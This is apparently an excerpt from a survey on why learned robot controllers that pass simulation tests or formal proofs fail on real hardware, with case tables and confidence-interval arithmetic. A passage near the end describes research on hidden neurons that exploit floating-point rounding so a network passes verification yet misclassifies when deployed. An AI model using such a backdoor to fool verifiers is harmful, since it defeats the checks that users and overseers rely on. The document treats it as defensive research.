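Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI's model of a five-fingered robot hand differed from the real hand. The real hand has deformable contacts, and its motors pull on tendons, whereas the simulated motors turned the joints directly. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning dexterity*, adds that friction, damping and rolling resistance are cumbersome to measure and change as the robot wears.

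Rigid contact forces switch on and off abruptly, which makes them awkward to compute. Many simulators therefore use soft contacts, which let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind OpenAI's simulator, works this way. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) modelled the cube as 26 rigid pieces and found that the soft contacts already behaved much like the slight elasticity of a real cube. They did have to bevel the edges of the pieces by 1.4 mm, because a cube with sharp edges was too hard to turn when its faces were slightly misaligned.

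Soft simulated contact can do more harm when parts have to fit tightly. If the contact acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a 5 N push makes the parts overlap by 0.5 mm. A simulated peg with a clearance of 0.1 mm could then slip past an edge that would stop a real one.

The joints also have friction and backlash, the slack that a motor must take up after reversing before the joint moves. Andrychowicz and colleagues added backlash to their simulator with a variable s for each joint that runs from −1 (slack fully taken up in one direction) to +1 (fully taken up in the other). A command moves s towards the end that matches its direction, and the joint responds only once s gets there. If a command moves s by 0.5 per step, the joint does not respond for the first four steps after a reversal. A policy trained without backlash would learn to control joints that respond immediately.

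### A hand that turns a block

OpenAI's 24-joint robot hand had to turn a block on its palm to a series of up to 50 target orientations. Motion-capture cameras tracked the fingertips and the block. OpenAI trained the policy only in simulation, with domain randomization of friction, masses, damping and other parameters. In simulation, the policy reached a median of 50 rotations, the maximum. On the real hand, the median was 13, and the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50.

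Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained further policies with parts of the randomization removed. They interleaved trials of all five policies on the same robot so that wear would affect each policy equally.

| Training conditions | Median rotations, real hand | Mean | Best of 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| No noise on measurements | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
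| No added effects (backlash, delays, random pushes and others) | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| None of these | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The policy in the last row learned the task in its own simulator from about 3 years of simulated experience, whereas the fully randomized version needed about 100 years to reach the same level.

Removing the backlash, delays and random pushes from training reduced performance as much as removing the variation in physical parameters. Effects that the simulator leaves out thus seem to matter about as much as wrong values for the effects it includes. The experiment cannot isolate friction, because training varied the friction coefficient (by up to 30% either way) only together with masses, damping, motor strength and gravity. Each row also comes from a single trained policy.

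The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down. Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. When the researchers locked the wrist joint and continued training, the median on the real hand rose to 28.5, while the simulated mean barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.2. Moving the wrist therefore barely affected performance in simulation but was a major cause of drops on the robot, although the researchers ran the two real tests at different times.

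### The same policy a year later

Akkaya and colleagues upgraded the hand by extending the rubber on the fingertips, enlarging a pulley in the wrist and replacing the devices that tension the tendons. They also improved the simulator. They then compared the 2018 policy with several new ones on the upgraded hand, running ten real trials of each.

| Policy | Mean rotations, simulation | Mean rotations, real hand | Median, real hand |
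|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The researchers presume that the old policy got worse because both the hand and the simulator had changed. A changed simulator can explain the lower simulated score, but the policy was fixed, so its drop on the real hand must come from the hand or the software around it. Evidence that a model is adequate can therefore stop being valid when someone repairs the machine.

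The automatic method starts from one simulator calibrated to the hand. It widens a parameter's range when the policy does well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the policy does badly there. The third and fourth policies in the table had the same network and training time and differed only in how the researchers set the ranges. The policy with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, where the test used the same ranges it had trained on, but the policy with automatic ranges managed about five times as many rotations on the real hand.

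The Rubik's cube was harder. The group started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand carry out a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns, which is as difficult as solving it. The hand also had to flip the cube 17 times to bring the right faces to the top, for a total of 43 steps. The best policy, which got the face angles from sensors inside the cube, completed at least half the steps in six of ten trials and all of them in two. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the same policy got halfway in two trials and never finished. A policy trained with manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 1.8 steps.

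Small error rates compound over long tasks. A hand that completes each step with 97% probability gets through 22 steps about half the time and 43 steps about a quarter of the time. The cube sometimes slipped, so that the whole cube turned instead of one face, but the policy usually tried again and succeeded.

### Pegs, gears and nuts

Assembly tasks show some of the largest recent gaps. In *CoRMA*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut. Their baseline was FORGE, a published method that trains assembly policies in simulation with force measurements. CoRMA adds a network that uses recent forces and movements to estimate the state of the contact, such as whether the part is sliding along an edge or has jammed. Neither policy used a camera. In the real tests, the group shifted the reported target position by about 3 mm to imitate camera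 error.

| Task | FORGE, simulation | FORGE, real arm | CoRMA, simulation | CoRMA, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 79/80 | 3/24 | 48/80 | 11/22 |
| Mesh a gear | 80/80 | 5/20 | 74/80 | 13/20 |
| Thread a nut | 54/80 | 0/20 | 73/80 | 16/27 |

FORGE did better than CoRMA in simulation on the first two tasks but worse on the real arm on all three. This does not establish that the policies fail because they misjudge contact, even though CoRMA adds an estimate of the contact and loses less performance on the real arm. The comparison favours CoRMA because its developers trained the FORGE policies themselves and ran them on an arm that FORGE was not designed for. They acknowledge that the software converting commands into joint movements, the arm's tracking errors and its flexibility all affect the results. They think the remaining gap probably comes from a mixture of dynamics,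 contact stiffness, friction, sensing, delay and controller timing, and they did not calibrate the simulator with real data to separate these.

In *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 93.3% on the real robot over four tasks, which also included a peg and a gear. This was only 2.7 percentage points below the rate in simulation. Their policy uses two wrist cameras and a force sensor. Before training the policy, they trained the part of the network that processes images and forces to predict how the arm's joints would move. Joint angles mean the same thing in a simulator and on a robot, whereas lighting and sensor offsets differ, so the network learns to ignore whatever does not help it predict joint motion.

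The group trained all its policies with the same network design and the same randomized physics, changing only how the network represents its measurements. Policies that relied on estimated object positions or combined the sensor signals in other ways lost much more performance on hardware. So in these tasks the simulated contact physics was good enough for a policy that represented its measurements well. That makes it less likely that friction alone explains FORGE's sharp drop in performance on the peg and the gear, though the two studies used different robots and sensors and had different position errors.

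### Slipping cups, soft cardboard and a light bin

The evidence that friction caused a failure is stronger when someone has seen an object slip. In *Objectives as Policies* (2026), a model trained on images and text writes a short program that scores possible movements, and a conventional planner searches in a simulator for the movement with the best score. The researchers chose programs that had already succeeded in simulation, and these succeeded in 32 of 40 runs on a real robot. In the clearest failures, the planner predicted a stable grasp on a 3D-printed cup, but the cup slipped. The same model had also estimated the friction coefficients for the simulator, and the researchers suspect that these estimates were far off. They did not measure the real values, though this would have been quick. They also moved the objects between simulation and the real runs, so some of the eight failures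 may have nothing to do with friction. Since a planner chooses the movements, this is only partly a case of a learned controller failing.

*PGDG* (2026) reports the same kind of failure for a learned policy that handles objects with two arms. In 40 real trials for each of four tasks, the main problem was unexpected slipping. *PGDG* attributes this to the cardboard objects, which dent and round off at the edges under pressure, whereas the simulated objects stay rigid. The deformation lowers the effective friction and tilts the contact surface. At μ = 0.5, the friction cone extends about 27 degrees from the perpendicular, so a force 20 degrees off holds. If the surface tilts 10 degrees the wrong way, the same force is 30 degrees off and the object slides.

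Some gaps have a simpler cause, such as a wrong object mass in the simulator. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired simulated episodes of a small robot arm with real ones. Each policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 67 pairs with different outcomes, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones, mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm pushed it out of place. Weighing the bin would have revealed this error before the first real episode. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that simulated success rates are an upper bound on real ones, but that comparisons between policies carry over.

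Comparisons between grasps carry over less well from simulation to hardware. In *ArtManip* (2026), a robot hand opened and closed hinged objects, completing at least one full cycle in 257 of 300 real attempts. Most failures came from how the fingers first touched the object. The simulator built each object from simple shapes, and the grasps that did best in simulation did not always do best on the robot. Small errors in shape or contact made grasps with little margin much less reliable. Once a finger lost contact with the moving part, the policy could not find the part again because the policy received readings only from the hand's own joints.

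A simulation test cannot rank methods that almost always pass it. *Kinematic-Tactile Aligned Dexterous Retargeting with Contact Wrench Space Alignment* (2026) compared three ways of making a robot hand move a filled cup. Two of them kept hold of it in 59 and 60 of 60 simulated runs, so the researchers used the real robot to compare them. The third, the existing method ManipTrans, succeeded in 43 simulated runs and in none on the real robot. Its success in simulation depended heavily on the load, with 20 successes in 20 runs for a cup of rice but only 11 in 20 for steel beads. ManipTrans was also run in a different simulator from the other two methods.

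Simulations of contact do not always overestimate success on hardware. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible, tendon-driven arm succeeded in 73% of simulated runs at both grasping an object and pressing a switch. On hardware it succeeded in 16 of 21 grasping runs (76%) and 18 of 23 switch-pressing runs (78%). The researchers take this as evidence that their simulator captures the arm's bending and contact well. But with only 21 real grasping runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%, so the simulator might still be off by 15 points in either direction.

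### Success counts and contact proofs

The simulated results for these arms and hands are success counts without a stated guarantee. The robots' failures on hardware show how misleading a simulated success rate can be, but they don't test a proof.

FORGE meshed the gear in all 80 simulated runs. If those runs were random draws, the zero-failure formula gives at most a 5.6% chance of failure in simulation, at 99% confidence. On the real arm, the policy failed in 15 of 20 runs. More simulated runs without a failure would have lowered the 5.6% bound but not the failure rate on the real arm.

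Contact also makes formal proofs harder because it multiplies the cases to check. In a two-dimensional model, a fingertip can be off the object, sticking to it, or sliding in either of two directions. Five fingertips then allow up to 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations at every time step. Many are physically impossible, but a verifier has to rule them out. The tool that verified the racing car already had trouble when a laser ray might hit either of two walls.

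When friction is uncertain, some properties cannot be proved because they are false for some of the friction values the model allows. Suppose the model of the block on the table allows any μ between 0.28 and 0.32. For a push at 10 cm, the reachable set must include both sliding and falling over, so no tool can prove that the block stays upright. For a slow push at 5 cm, the block slides at every μ in that range, so the proof can succeed. That proof would still not cover a cardboard box that dents under the finger.

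## How the cases compare

Of the sixteen hardware failures in the table, only one followed a formal proof, and three followed statistical verification. The other twelve followed simulated tests, in one case combined with a probabilistic certificate for a safety filter.

| Machine and study | Assurance beforehand | What went wrong on hardware | Stated cause | Basis for the cause | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
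| Racing car in a hallway, Ivanov and colleagues | Formally verified | Hit walls | Reflected laser rays | Reproduced in simulation, mostly removed on hardware | Noise in training failed; a later proof with learned faults has no hardware test |
| Cart-pole, early policy, Curcio and colleagues | Statistically verified on a small region | Did not stabilize the pole | Small verified region, no training noise | Inferred | Longer training on a larger region worked |
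| Cart-pole, residual policies, Cao and colleagues | Statistically verified | Kept oscillating | Linear controller from an approximate model | Inferred | Plain policy worked |
| Quadrotor, residual policies, Cao and colleagues | Statistically verified | Crashed | Linear controller from an approximate model | Inferred | Plain policy worked |
| Cart-pole, balancing, Xu and Tran | Validated in simulation | Dropped the pole, left the track or shook | Missing cart damping | Inferred from a sensitivity ranking | Detailed model worked |
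| Cart-pole, swing-up, Xu and Tran's later paper | Validated in simulation | Broke a wheel | Noise | Reproduced in simulation | Filter and domain randomization worked for one policy |
| Racing quadrotor, Mysore and colleagues | Validated in simulation | Motors overheated | Badly balanced reward | Inferred | New reward, inputs and training targets worked |
| Quadrotor flying circles, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | Validated in simulation | Strayed further from its path | Unresolved | Replayed flights cleared the battery model | Voltage reading helped |
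| Quadrotor with a learned safety filter, Pan and colleagues | Validated in simulation, with a 90% certificate | Crossed the safety limit in wind | None given | None | Fixed worst-case margin breached less |
| Quadrotor getting up after a fall | Validated in simulation | Drifted, sometimes crashed | Unreliable ground-speed sensor | Inferred | None |
| Racing car on a track, Hamilton and colleagues | Validated in simulation | Hit the side of the track | Overfitting to the simulator | Inferred | None |
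| Model car with a camera, Stocco and colleagues | Validated in simulation | Left the road on laps that were clean in simulation | Delay, friction, battery or image noise | Inferred | None |
| Full-size car, Fremont and colleagues | Searched for failures in simulation | Came too close to a pedestrian dummy in a test it had passed | Perception, prediction or planning | Inferred from replayed data | None |
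| Robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues | Validated in simulation | Dropped the block sooner | Wrist movement, unmodeled effects | Partly removed on hardware | Domain randomization helped |
| Assembly arm, *CoRMA* | Validated in simulation | Failed most insertions | Mixture of contact, sensing and timing | Inferred | Estimating the contact state helped |
| Small arm with a bin, *SO-101 Bench* | Validated in simulation | Pushed the bin away | Real bin lighter than the simulated one | Inferred | None |

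Proofs are rare partly because the tools accept few kinds of network. Two of the tools that returned errors on the Lego-road network of Bukhari and colleagues could not attempt the proof because they did not support some of the network's operations.

Researchers tested the stated cause of failure by experiment in only three cases. Ivanov and colleagues removed laser rays in simulation and covered reflective surfaces in the hallway, Xu and Tran reproduced the swing-up policy's violent switching by adding noise, and OpenAI locked the robot hand's wrist. In the other cases, a successful remedy is weak evidence for the diagnosis because the remedy usually changed several things at once. For example, the detailed cart-pole model restored the cart's damping, the motor's inertia and the pole's full inertia.

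### Sorting the causes

Most of the stated causes are missing physics, wrong parameters, sensor faults or timing.

Missing physics means the model has no term for an effect, such as cart damping or wind. Such an omission doesn't always matter, as Bates showed by training without friction. Hwangbo and colleagues trained their quadrotor without disturbances, and it stayed stable. Its tracking error was larger than that of optimization-based controllers, and they blamed the lack of disturbances in training.

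A wrong parameter, such as the mass of the plastic bin, is easier to find than an effect the model leaves out, because someone only has to measure it. Controllers normally tolerate some error in parameters. When Bates changed the pole's length and the cart's mass on the real rig, the pendulum still balanced for a short time.

The evidence is strongest for sensor faults. They account for the racing car's crashes and, together with noisy commands, for the broken wheel. The ground-speed sensor on the fall-recovery quadrotor is probably another example, though nobody tested it separately.

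Researchers named delay as a possible cause of failure for the model car, the assembly arm and the balancing cart-pole, but none of them changed only the delay to see whether the failure went away. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a more careful approach for another pendulum. The simulator used parameters identified from the hardware, and the policy was trained with disturbances more severe than it would usually meet. Tests showed that it tolerated delays longer than the measured one. The policy then ran on the real pendulum without further training, for 162 seconds on a stationary board and 338 seconds in a second setting.

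Three cases fit none of these groups because their stated causes lay in training: the racing quadrotor's reward, the early cart-pole policy's small region and the track car's overfitting. A better plant model might not have helped the racing quadrotor, since its motor commands were already rough in simulation.

### What a bounded disturbance can cover

A bounded disturbance is an extra term in the plant model that can take any value within a stated range at each step. A proof that includes this term holds for every effect that stays within the range, including effects nobody has identified.

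Wind fits this description well because it acts as a push of limited strength, and the robust filter in Pan and colleagues' tests handled it that way.

A verifier could also account for cart damping by treating it as a bounded push. With Xu and Tran's constants, the damping on a cart moving at 0.3 m/s is 1.6 N, roughly the force that one volt produces, so the verifier could allow any push of up to 1.6 N in either direction. This is more pessimistic than necessary because real damping only opposes the motion, while the allowed pushes include ones that speed the cart up.

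A fixed disturbance bound is a poor fit for the error in the pole's inertia because the error grows with the command. The two models' accelerations of the pole differ by 2.1 rad/s² per volt, or 21 rad/s² at the full 10 V. In the simple model, gravity accelerates a pole tilted by 11.5 degrees at about 7 rad/s², so a disturbance of 21 rad/s² would be hard for any controller to reject. The verifier should instead treat the pole's acceleration per volt as an uncertain parameter between 3.5 and 5.6 rad/s², which keeps the error small when the command is small.

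Delay can be modeled as a bounded measurement error, but this is imprecise. A late measurement differs from the current one by at most the speed multiplied by the delay. For the verified racing car, a delay of 100 ms would mean an error of up to 24 cm, more than the width of the starting band. The verifier would also allow the error to take any value within that bound at each step. A more precise proof would include previous readings or commands in the model's state.

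Other effects change the structure of the system. Saturated motors stop responding to larger commands, and a block that tips over follows different equations from one that slides. When a surface reflects a laser ray away from the sensor, a maximum reading no longer implies open space.

The model could formally cover the reflection by allowing an error of several metres on every ray, but the readings would then give the controller almost no information. Waite and colleagues made the proof possible by modelling which rays fail and where.

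Cao and colleagues make a similar distinction, concluding that zero-mean noise during training improves robustness to unmodeled dynamics but that a structural bias, such as the fixed linear controller in a residual policy, can keep the guarantee from holding on hardware.

### Sudden and gradual failures

Some failures, such as the broken wheel, happened within seconds. Others developed slowly, such as the overheating of the racing quadrotor's motors and the drift that began after 15 seconds of apparent balance in one of Xu and Tran's runs.

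A steady disturbance can also reduce accuracy without causing a failure. When Curcio and colleagues released their noise-trained cart-pole 10 cm from its target, its average position error was 4 mm in still air and 31 mm with the fan on. The fan raised the error from 5 mm to 27 mm when the release distance was 20 cm, but the error stayed at 3 mm when it was 28 cm. The cart remained well inside its 35 cm limit in all these runs.

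Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that autonomous racing tends to produce abrupt failures because cars near their grip limit have little margin. They illustrate this with a conceptual curve, not based on measurements, in which stability collapses beyond a certain latency. The mechanism is sound, however, and the earlier steering example had a similar sharp threshold.

Short hardware tests are unlikely to reveal every kind of failure. The racing car's seven-second runs were long enough to reveal bad turns but too short to reveal a drift that started after 15 seconds. Failures caused by motor heat may take even longer to appear.

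Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend designs whose performance declines smoothly as conditions get worse. They also say that hybrid and residual designs directly address errors in the physical model. The residual policies that failed in the 2026 cart-pole and quadrotor tests are evidence against the second claim.

### Warnings before the first run

Four checks could have given some warning before deployment, though the fourth did so only on hardware.

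| Check | Where it would have helped | Where it would have misled |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of verification | Racing car: three of the four worst controllers needed narrow slices or had no proof | One of the worst passed easily, and two fairly safe ones did not |
| Second simulator | Early quadrotor policies failed in it | Residual quadrotor and simple-model cart-pole policies passed, then failed on hardware |
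| Sensitivity ranking | Cart damping ranked higher under the policy that failed | Without a controller, damping looked harmless |
| Different control rate | Residual cart-pole policies oscillated more at 100 Hz on hardware | Simulated scores barely differed, and the quadrotor crashed at both rates |

Only one study has data on whether verification difficulty warns of failure on hardware. Four of its racing car controllers were safe in fewer than half of their runs in the uncovered hallway. Using the published proofs, extra tests on every controller that failed to pass verification in 0.5 cm slices would have covered five controllers, including three of these four. Using the preprint's proofs, the tests would have covered seven, including all four. Testing the six controllers trained with DDPG would also have covered all four, along with only two others. In this sample, verification difficulty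 was no better a warning than the choice of training algorithm.

A failed proof can also be due more to the tool than to the network. Bukhari and colleagues trained a second version of their network with a penalty for breaking the property they wanted to prove, and it satisfied the property much more often in tests. But for tiny image changes, the tool bounded the horizontal position between pixels 8 and 107, nearly the same as the 9 to 107 for the ordinary network.

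Five policy designs were tested both in a second simulator and on hardware. All five passed in the simulator, but only three worked on hardware. Nobody flew the early quadrotor policies that failed in the second simulator, so the number of false alarms is unknown. One of those policies followed the course more closely at first but crashed later, so a shorter simulation would have favoured it. Simulating many starting states is more informative than a single run, as with the simple-model cart-pole policy.

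Xu and Tran calculated their sensitivity ranking only after the failure and describe it as preliminary. They also found that one of their two methods for calculating sensitivities was inaccurate with these networks, because the method requires a smooth response and the networks' response has kinks. A ranking also omits any effects that the model leaves out, such as dry friction or delay.

The evidence on control rates comes from Cao and colleagues, who trained separate policies for 50 and 100 Hz. In simulation, the residual and plain cart-pole policies both scored only slightly lower at 100 Hz, so the scores did not reveal that the residual design would oscillate on the rig. Changing the rate can also expose a training problem rather than a delay in the plant. Cao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning struggles at high rates because consecutive states become almost identical. Running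 one fixed policy at several rates in a simulator that includes delay would better separate the two explanations.

The racing quadrotor's rough commands and the swing-up policy's violent switching under noise could also have served as warnings in the original simulators. Finding them requires examining the commands as well as the machine's motion, but not a second plant model.

### Verified controllers that held on hardware

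In their two 2026 papers, the Sapienza and Munich researchers ran 17 statistically verified neural policies on real machines. Nine balanced the cart-pole or completed the quadrotor's course, and the other eight failed to stabilize, oscillated or crashed. Oscillating may not have violated the guarantee, so there were probably fewer than eight violations.

The design of the policy made a large difference. All 17 policies had passed the same kind of check, but nine of the eleven plain policies worked on real hardware and none of the six residual ones did. The successes include the policies from Curcio and colleagues that coped with a fan absent from their training.

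None of the racing car's ten formally verified controllers was safe in all 20 of its runs. The best two were safe in 19, and each crashed once in the hallway with its reflective surfaces uncovered. When most of those surfaces were covered, the ten controllers together were safe in 90 of 100 runs, which is the best available estimate of how often the verified controllers were safe when the scanner model was roughly right.

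The 2022 study that added a measured gap to its model also reported only successes. These results are encouraging, but a few successful demonstrations establish only a weak lower bound on reliability.

### What sixteen cases cannot show

Ten hardware runs per controller is a large number for these studies. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with the observed runs, assuming the runs are independent and equally difficult.

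| Safe runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

The interval for 9 safe runs out of 10 goes from 55.5% to 99.7%. If the true rate of safe runs were 55.5%, a controller would have nine or more safe runs out of ten only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 99.7%, the controller would have nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A controller with this result could therefore be nearly perfect or crash in almost half of its runs.

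Comparisons between controllers are also uncertain. If one controller is safe in 9 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 10, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in seven if the two were equally safe. The second would have to drop to 3 safe runs for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The sample is also biased. A group that abandons a controller after a crash may never publish the result. Published failures often serve as a comparison for a better design, as in six of the sixteen cases. The abstract of Cao and colleagues' paper reports safe transfer to hardware and does not mention the two quadrotor crashes. Failures with a known remedy are therefore probably overrepresented.

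Several groups trained multiple policies and deployed only those that performed best in simulation, which adds another bias because their hardware results come from favourable candidates. Comparisons can have the opposite bias for a rival method if researchers spend less effort on it than on their own.

These sixteen cases can't give a failure rate for learned controllers because they were included for having failed. A review would need to count successes as well. The racing survey by Maghsoumi and Fallah compares six studies, all with real hardware. It finds that four fully report a quantitative comparison between simulation and reality, and only one fully analyzes the whole system, from sensing to computing time. The survey gives no failure rate.

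The closest figure comes from Mysore and colleagues, who write that only one of dozens of policies from the earlier quadrotor project was controllable in the air. If "dozens" means at least 24, the success rate was about 4% or less. The earlier researchers had to find usable policies by trial flights. After the group redesigned the reward, inputs and training targets, every policy it trained could fly the same aircraft. The transfer rate depended heavily on how the group trained its policies, so an average over different methods would be little help in predicting the rate for a new one.

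## How much a proof about a model says about the machine

An engineer who uses a proof about a model to conclude that a real machine is safe relies on six premises. The proof establishes only the one in the top row of this table.

| Premise | What can support it | A case where it failed or came into doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds for the plant model | A proof | Two neural controllers for a simulated highway car |
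| The deployed network is the one the verifier checked | Bounds on rounding errors | Image classifiers built to deceive verifiers |
| The model covers the plant | Measurements of the machine | Cart-pole policy trained on the simplified model |
| Sensors and timing behave as modelled | Recorded readings and delays | Racing car in the reflective hallway |
| Operation stays in the verified region | Checks while the machine runs | Cart-pole policies released 0.28 m from their target |
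| The formal property captures what people mean by safe | Judgement | Cart-pole policies that kept swinging inside their limits |

A machine can still be safe when one of these premises is false, but the proof is then no longer the reason to trust it. For example, the noise-trained policies of August 2026 coped with a fan that their verification did not include.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

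Verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because rounding discards the 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Good verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the ideal network are correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness. It proves that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, meaning that its bounds may not contain every output the deployed network can produce.

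They then exploited the difference by inserting a few neurons into a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The output of these neurons depends on the order or precision of the additions, and it could switch the whole network to wrong answers. On a graphics processor, one of the altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it received ten at a time, and 0.11% when it received them one by one.

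The group tried eight published verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them caught the easiest of these backdoors. None caught the backdoor that reacts to a change of precision or the one that reacts to a rare order of additions. The rare order never occurred in the eight computing environments the group tested, so those tests did not reveal that backdoor either.

This evidence applies more to sabotage than to ordinary controllers. Training is very unlikely to produce neurons that add and subtract 2⁵³, and the networks in these tests were image classifiers, not controllers. A small controller on a microcontroller also usually adds its numbers in a fixed order. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the machine.

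Even without sabotage, small errors can cause trouble if the controller works at the edge of what is safe. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) study this problem in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* for control envelopes, which are rules that specify which commands are safe in each state and leave the controller free to choose among them.

Their toy robot drives towards a wall and picks a new speed v every T seconds. At a distance p from the wall, the envelope allows any speed from zero up to p/T, so the robot never reaches the wall before its next choice. In exact arithmetic this rule is provably safe. But suppose T is 1 second, the robot is 10 cm from the wall, and its real speed can differ from the commanded one by 0.25 m/s. Even if it commands a stop, it may creep forward at 0.25 m/s and hit the wall. Stopping further away only postpones the collision, because the errors can add up from step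 to step. If the envelope also allows reversing, the robot can command −0.2 m/s. It then moves forward by at most 5 cm, so it is still at least 5 cm from the wall and can keep backing away.

An earlier proof for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, had the same weakness. The envelope let the car close in until only full braking could prevent a crash, so any shortfall in braking meant a collision. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the new one safe. They then verified a network with more than 12,000 parameters for any error of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. This check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the version that assumed no error.

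Networks that choose between braking, coasting and accelerating are harder to protect, because a tiny error can flip the command near the boundary between two choices. The proof has to show that flips happen only where both commands are safe. The group proved this for a second cruise-control network with output errors of up to 0.01.

A single bound on the error in the command can cover both rounding and actuator error, but sensor error needs its own bound. Neither bound covers mistakes in the equations of motion. The group calculated how long its code would take to run on a chip but did not drive a car with it. Still, this premise is probably the easiest of the unproved ones to establish. No researcher named rounding as the cause of any of the sixteen hardware failures.

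### A highway proof that disagreed with the simulator

Prebet and colleagues had trouble with the model before any hardware was involved. Their proof that a highway car never collides in its lane covers an envelope of allowed actions rather than a particular network. When following another car, the car may do anything that still lets it stop in time if the one ahead brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s. The front car can brake at 5 m/s², while the rear car can rely on only 3 m/s² and may take a second to react. The front car stops after 90 m. The rear car covers 30 m before it brakes and 150 m while braking, so it needs a gap of 90 m plus a car's length. If its brakes reliably delivered 5 m/s², 30 m plus a car's length would be enough.

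A proof about the envelope applies to a network only if the network always stays within the envelope. The group trained two networks in a widely used highway simulator and checked both. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network could output an unsafe command. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop, all of which could have been prevented by braking in time.

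The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond. The group trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 random simulated runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 clean runs support a failure rate of at most about 0.5%, at 99% confidence. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions of starting states that the random runs had missed. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

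The proof's model came from a written specification, and the simulator disagreed with it in several ways:

- In the specification, the command to brake always slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up.
- The simulated car always braked at full power, while the specification allows for weaker brakes.
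- The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.
- In 221 simulated runs, the car crashed although it was making an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The simulator was advancing the motion in coarse time steps, and with finer steps these crashes disappeared.

The group changed the setting for the brake command before training its own networks, and treated the specification as correct throughout. They acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong. Nobody compared the model or the specification with a car, so their disagreement shows only that at least one of them would be wrong about any real car.

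The highway proof also shows how narrow a verified region and a formal property can be. Each theorem covers only one other car, ahead or behind. The safe fallback is to brake for a car ahead and accelerate for one behind, but a car between two others cannot do both. To check the second network with up to five cars, the group assumed that each car further ahead is faster than the one following it, which is false whenever traffic bunches up. The property checked for the networks concerns only the car ahead, so a network could satisfy it by braking hard even with a lorry behind.

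### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much the unproved premises can matter. Let a be the probability that the model is adequate, including its sensors and timing. Let s be the probability that the controller is safe if the model is adequate, and b the probability that it is safe if the model is not. Then the probability that the real machine is safe is

P = a × s + (1 − a) × b

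If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, a perfect proof makes s equal to 1, and P is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

| Adequacy a | Strength of the proof s | Probability that the machine is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.960 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.951 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.971 |

Replacing the perfect proof with a 99% guarantee lowers the estimate by 0.009, while raising the model's adequacy from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by 0.02. A statistical guarantee for a better model can therefore give a higher estimate than a perfect proof for a worse one.

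These inputs are only illustrative. The value b = 0.6 is close to the 64% of runs in which the racing car's verified controllers were safe in the uncovered hallway, but no study gives a value for a.

The comparison can also mislead, because one percentage point of s adds 0.9 points of safety here, while one point of a adds only 0.4. Adequacy matters more in the table because it has further to rise. A proof already at 99% can gain at most one more point, and even a perfect proof leaves a 4% chance of failure, all of it due to the model.

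Errors in the terms may also be correlated. A team that simplifies its plant model so that a tool can finish the proof raises s and may lower a. With the numbers above, going from 99% to a perfect proof helps only if the simplification lowers adequacy by less than 2.25 points. Leaving the slip angle out of the racing car's model seems to have lowered adequacy very little, but the researchers knew this only because they compared the simplified model with the car's motion.

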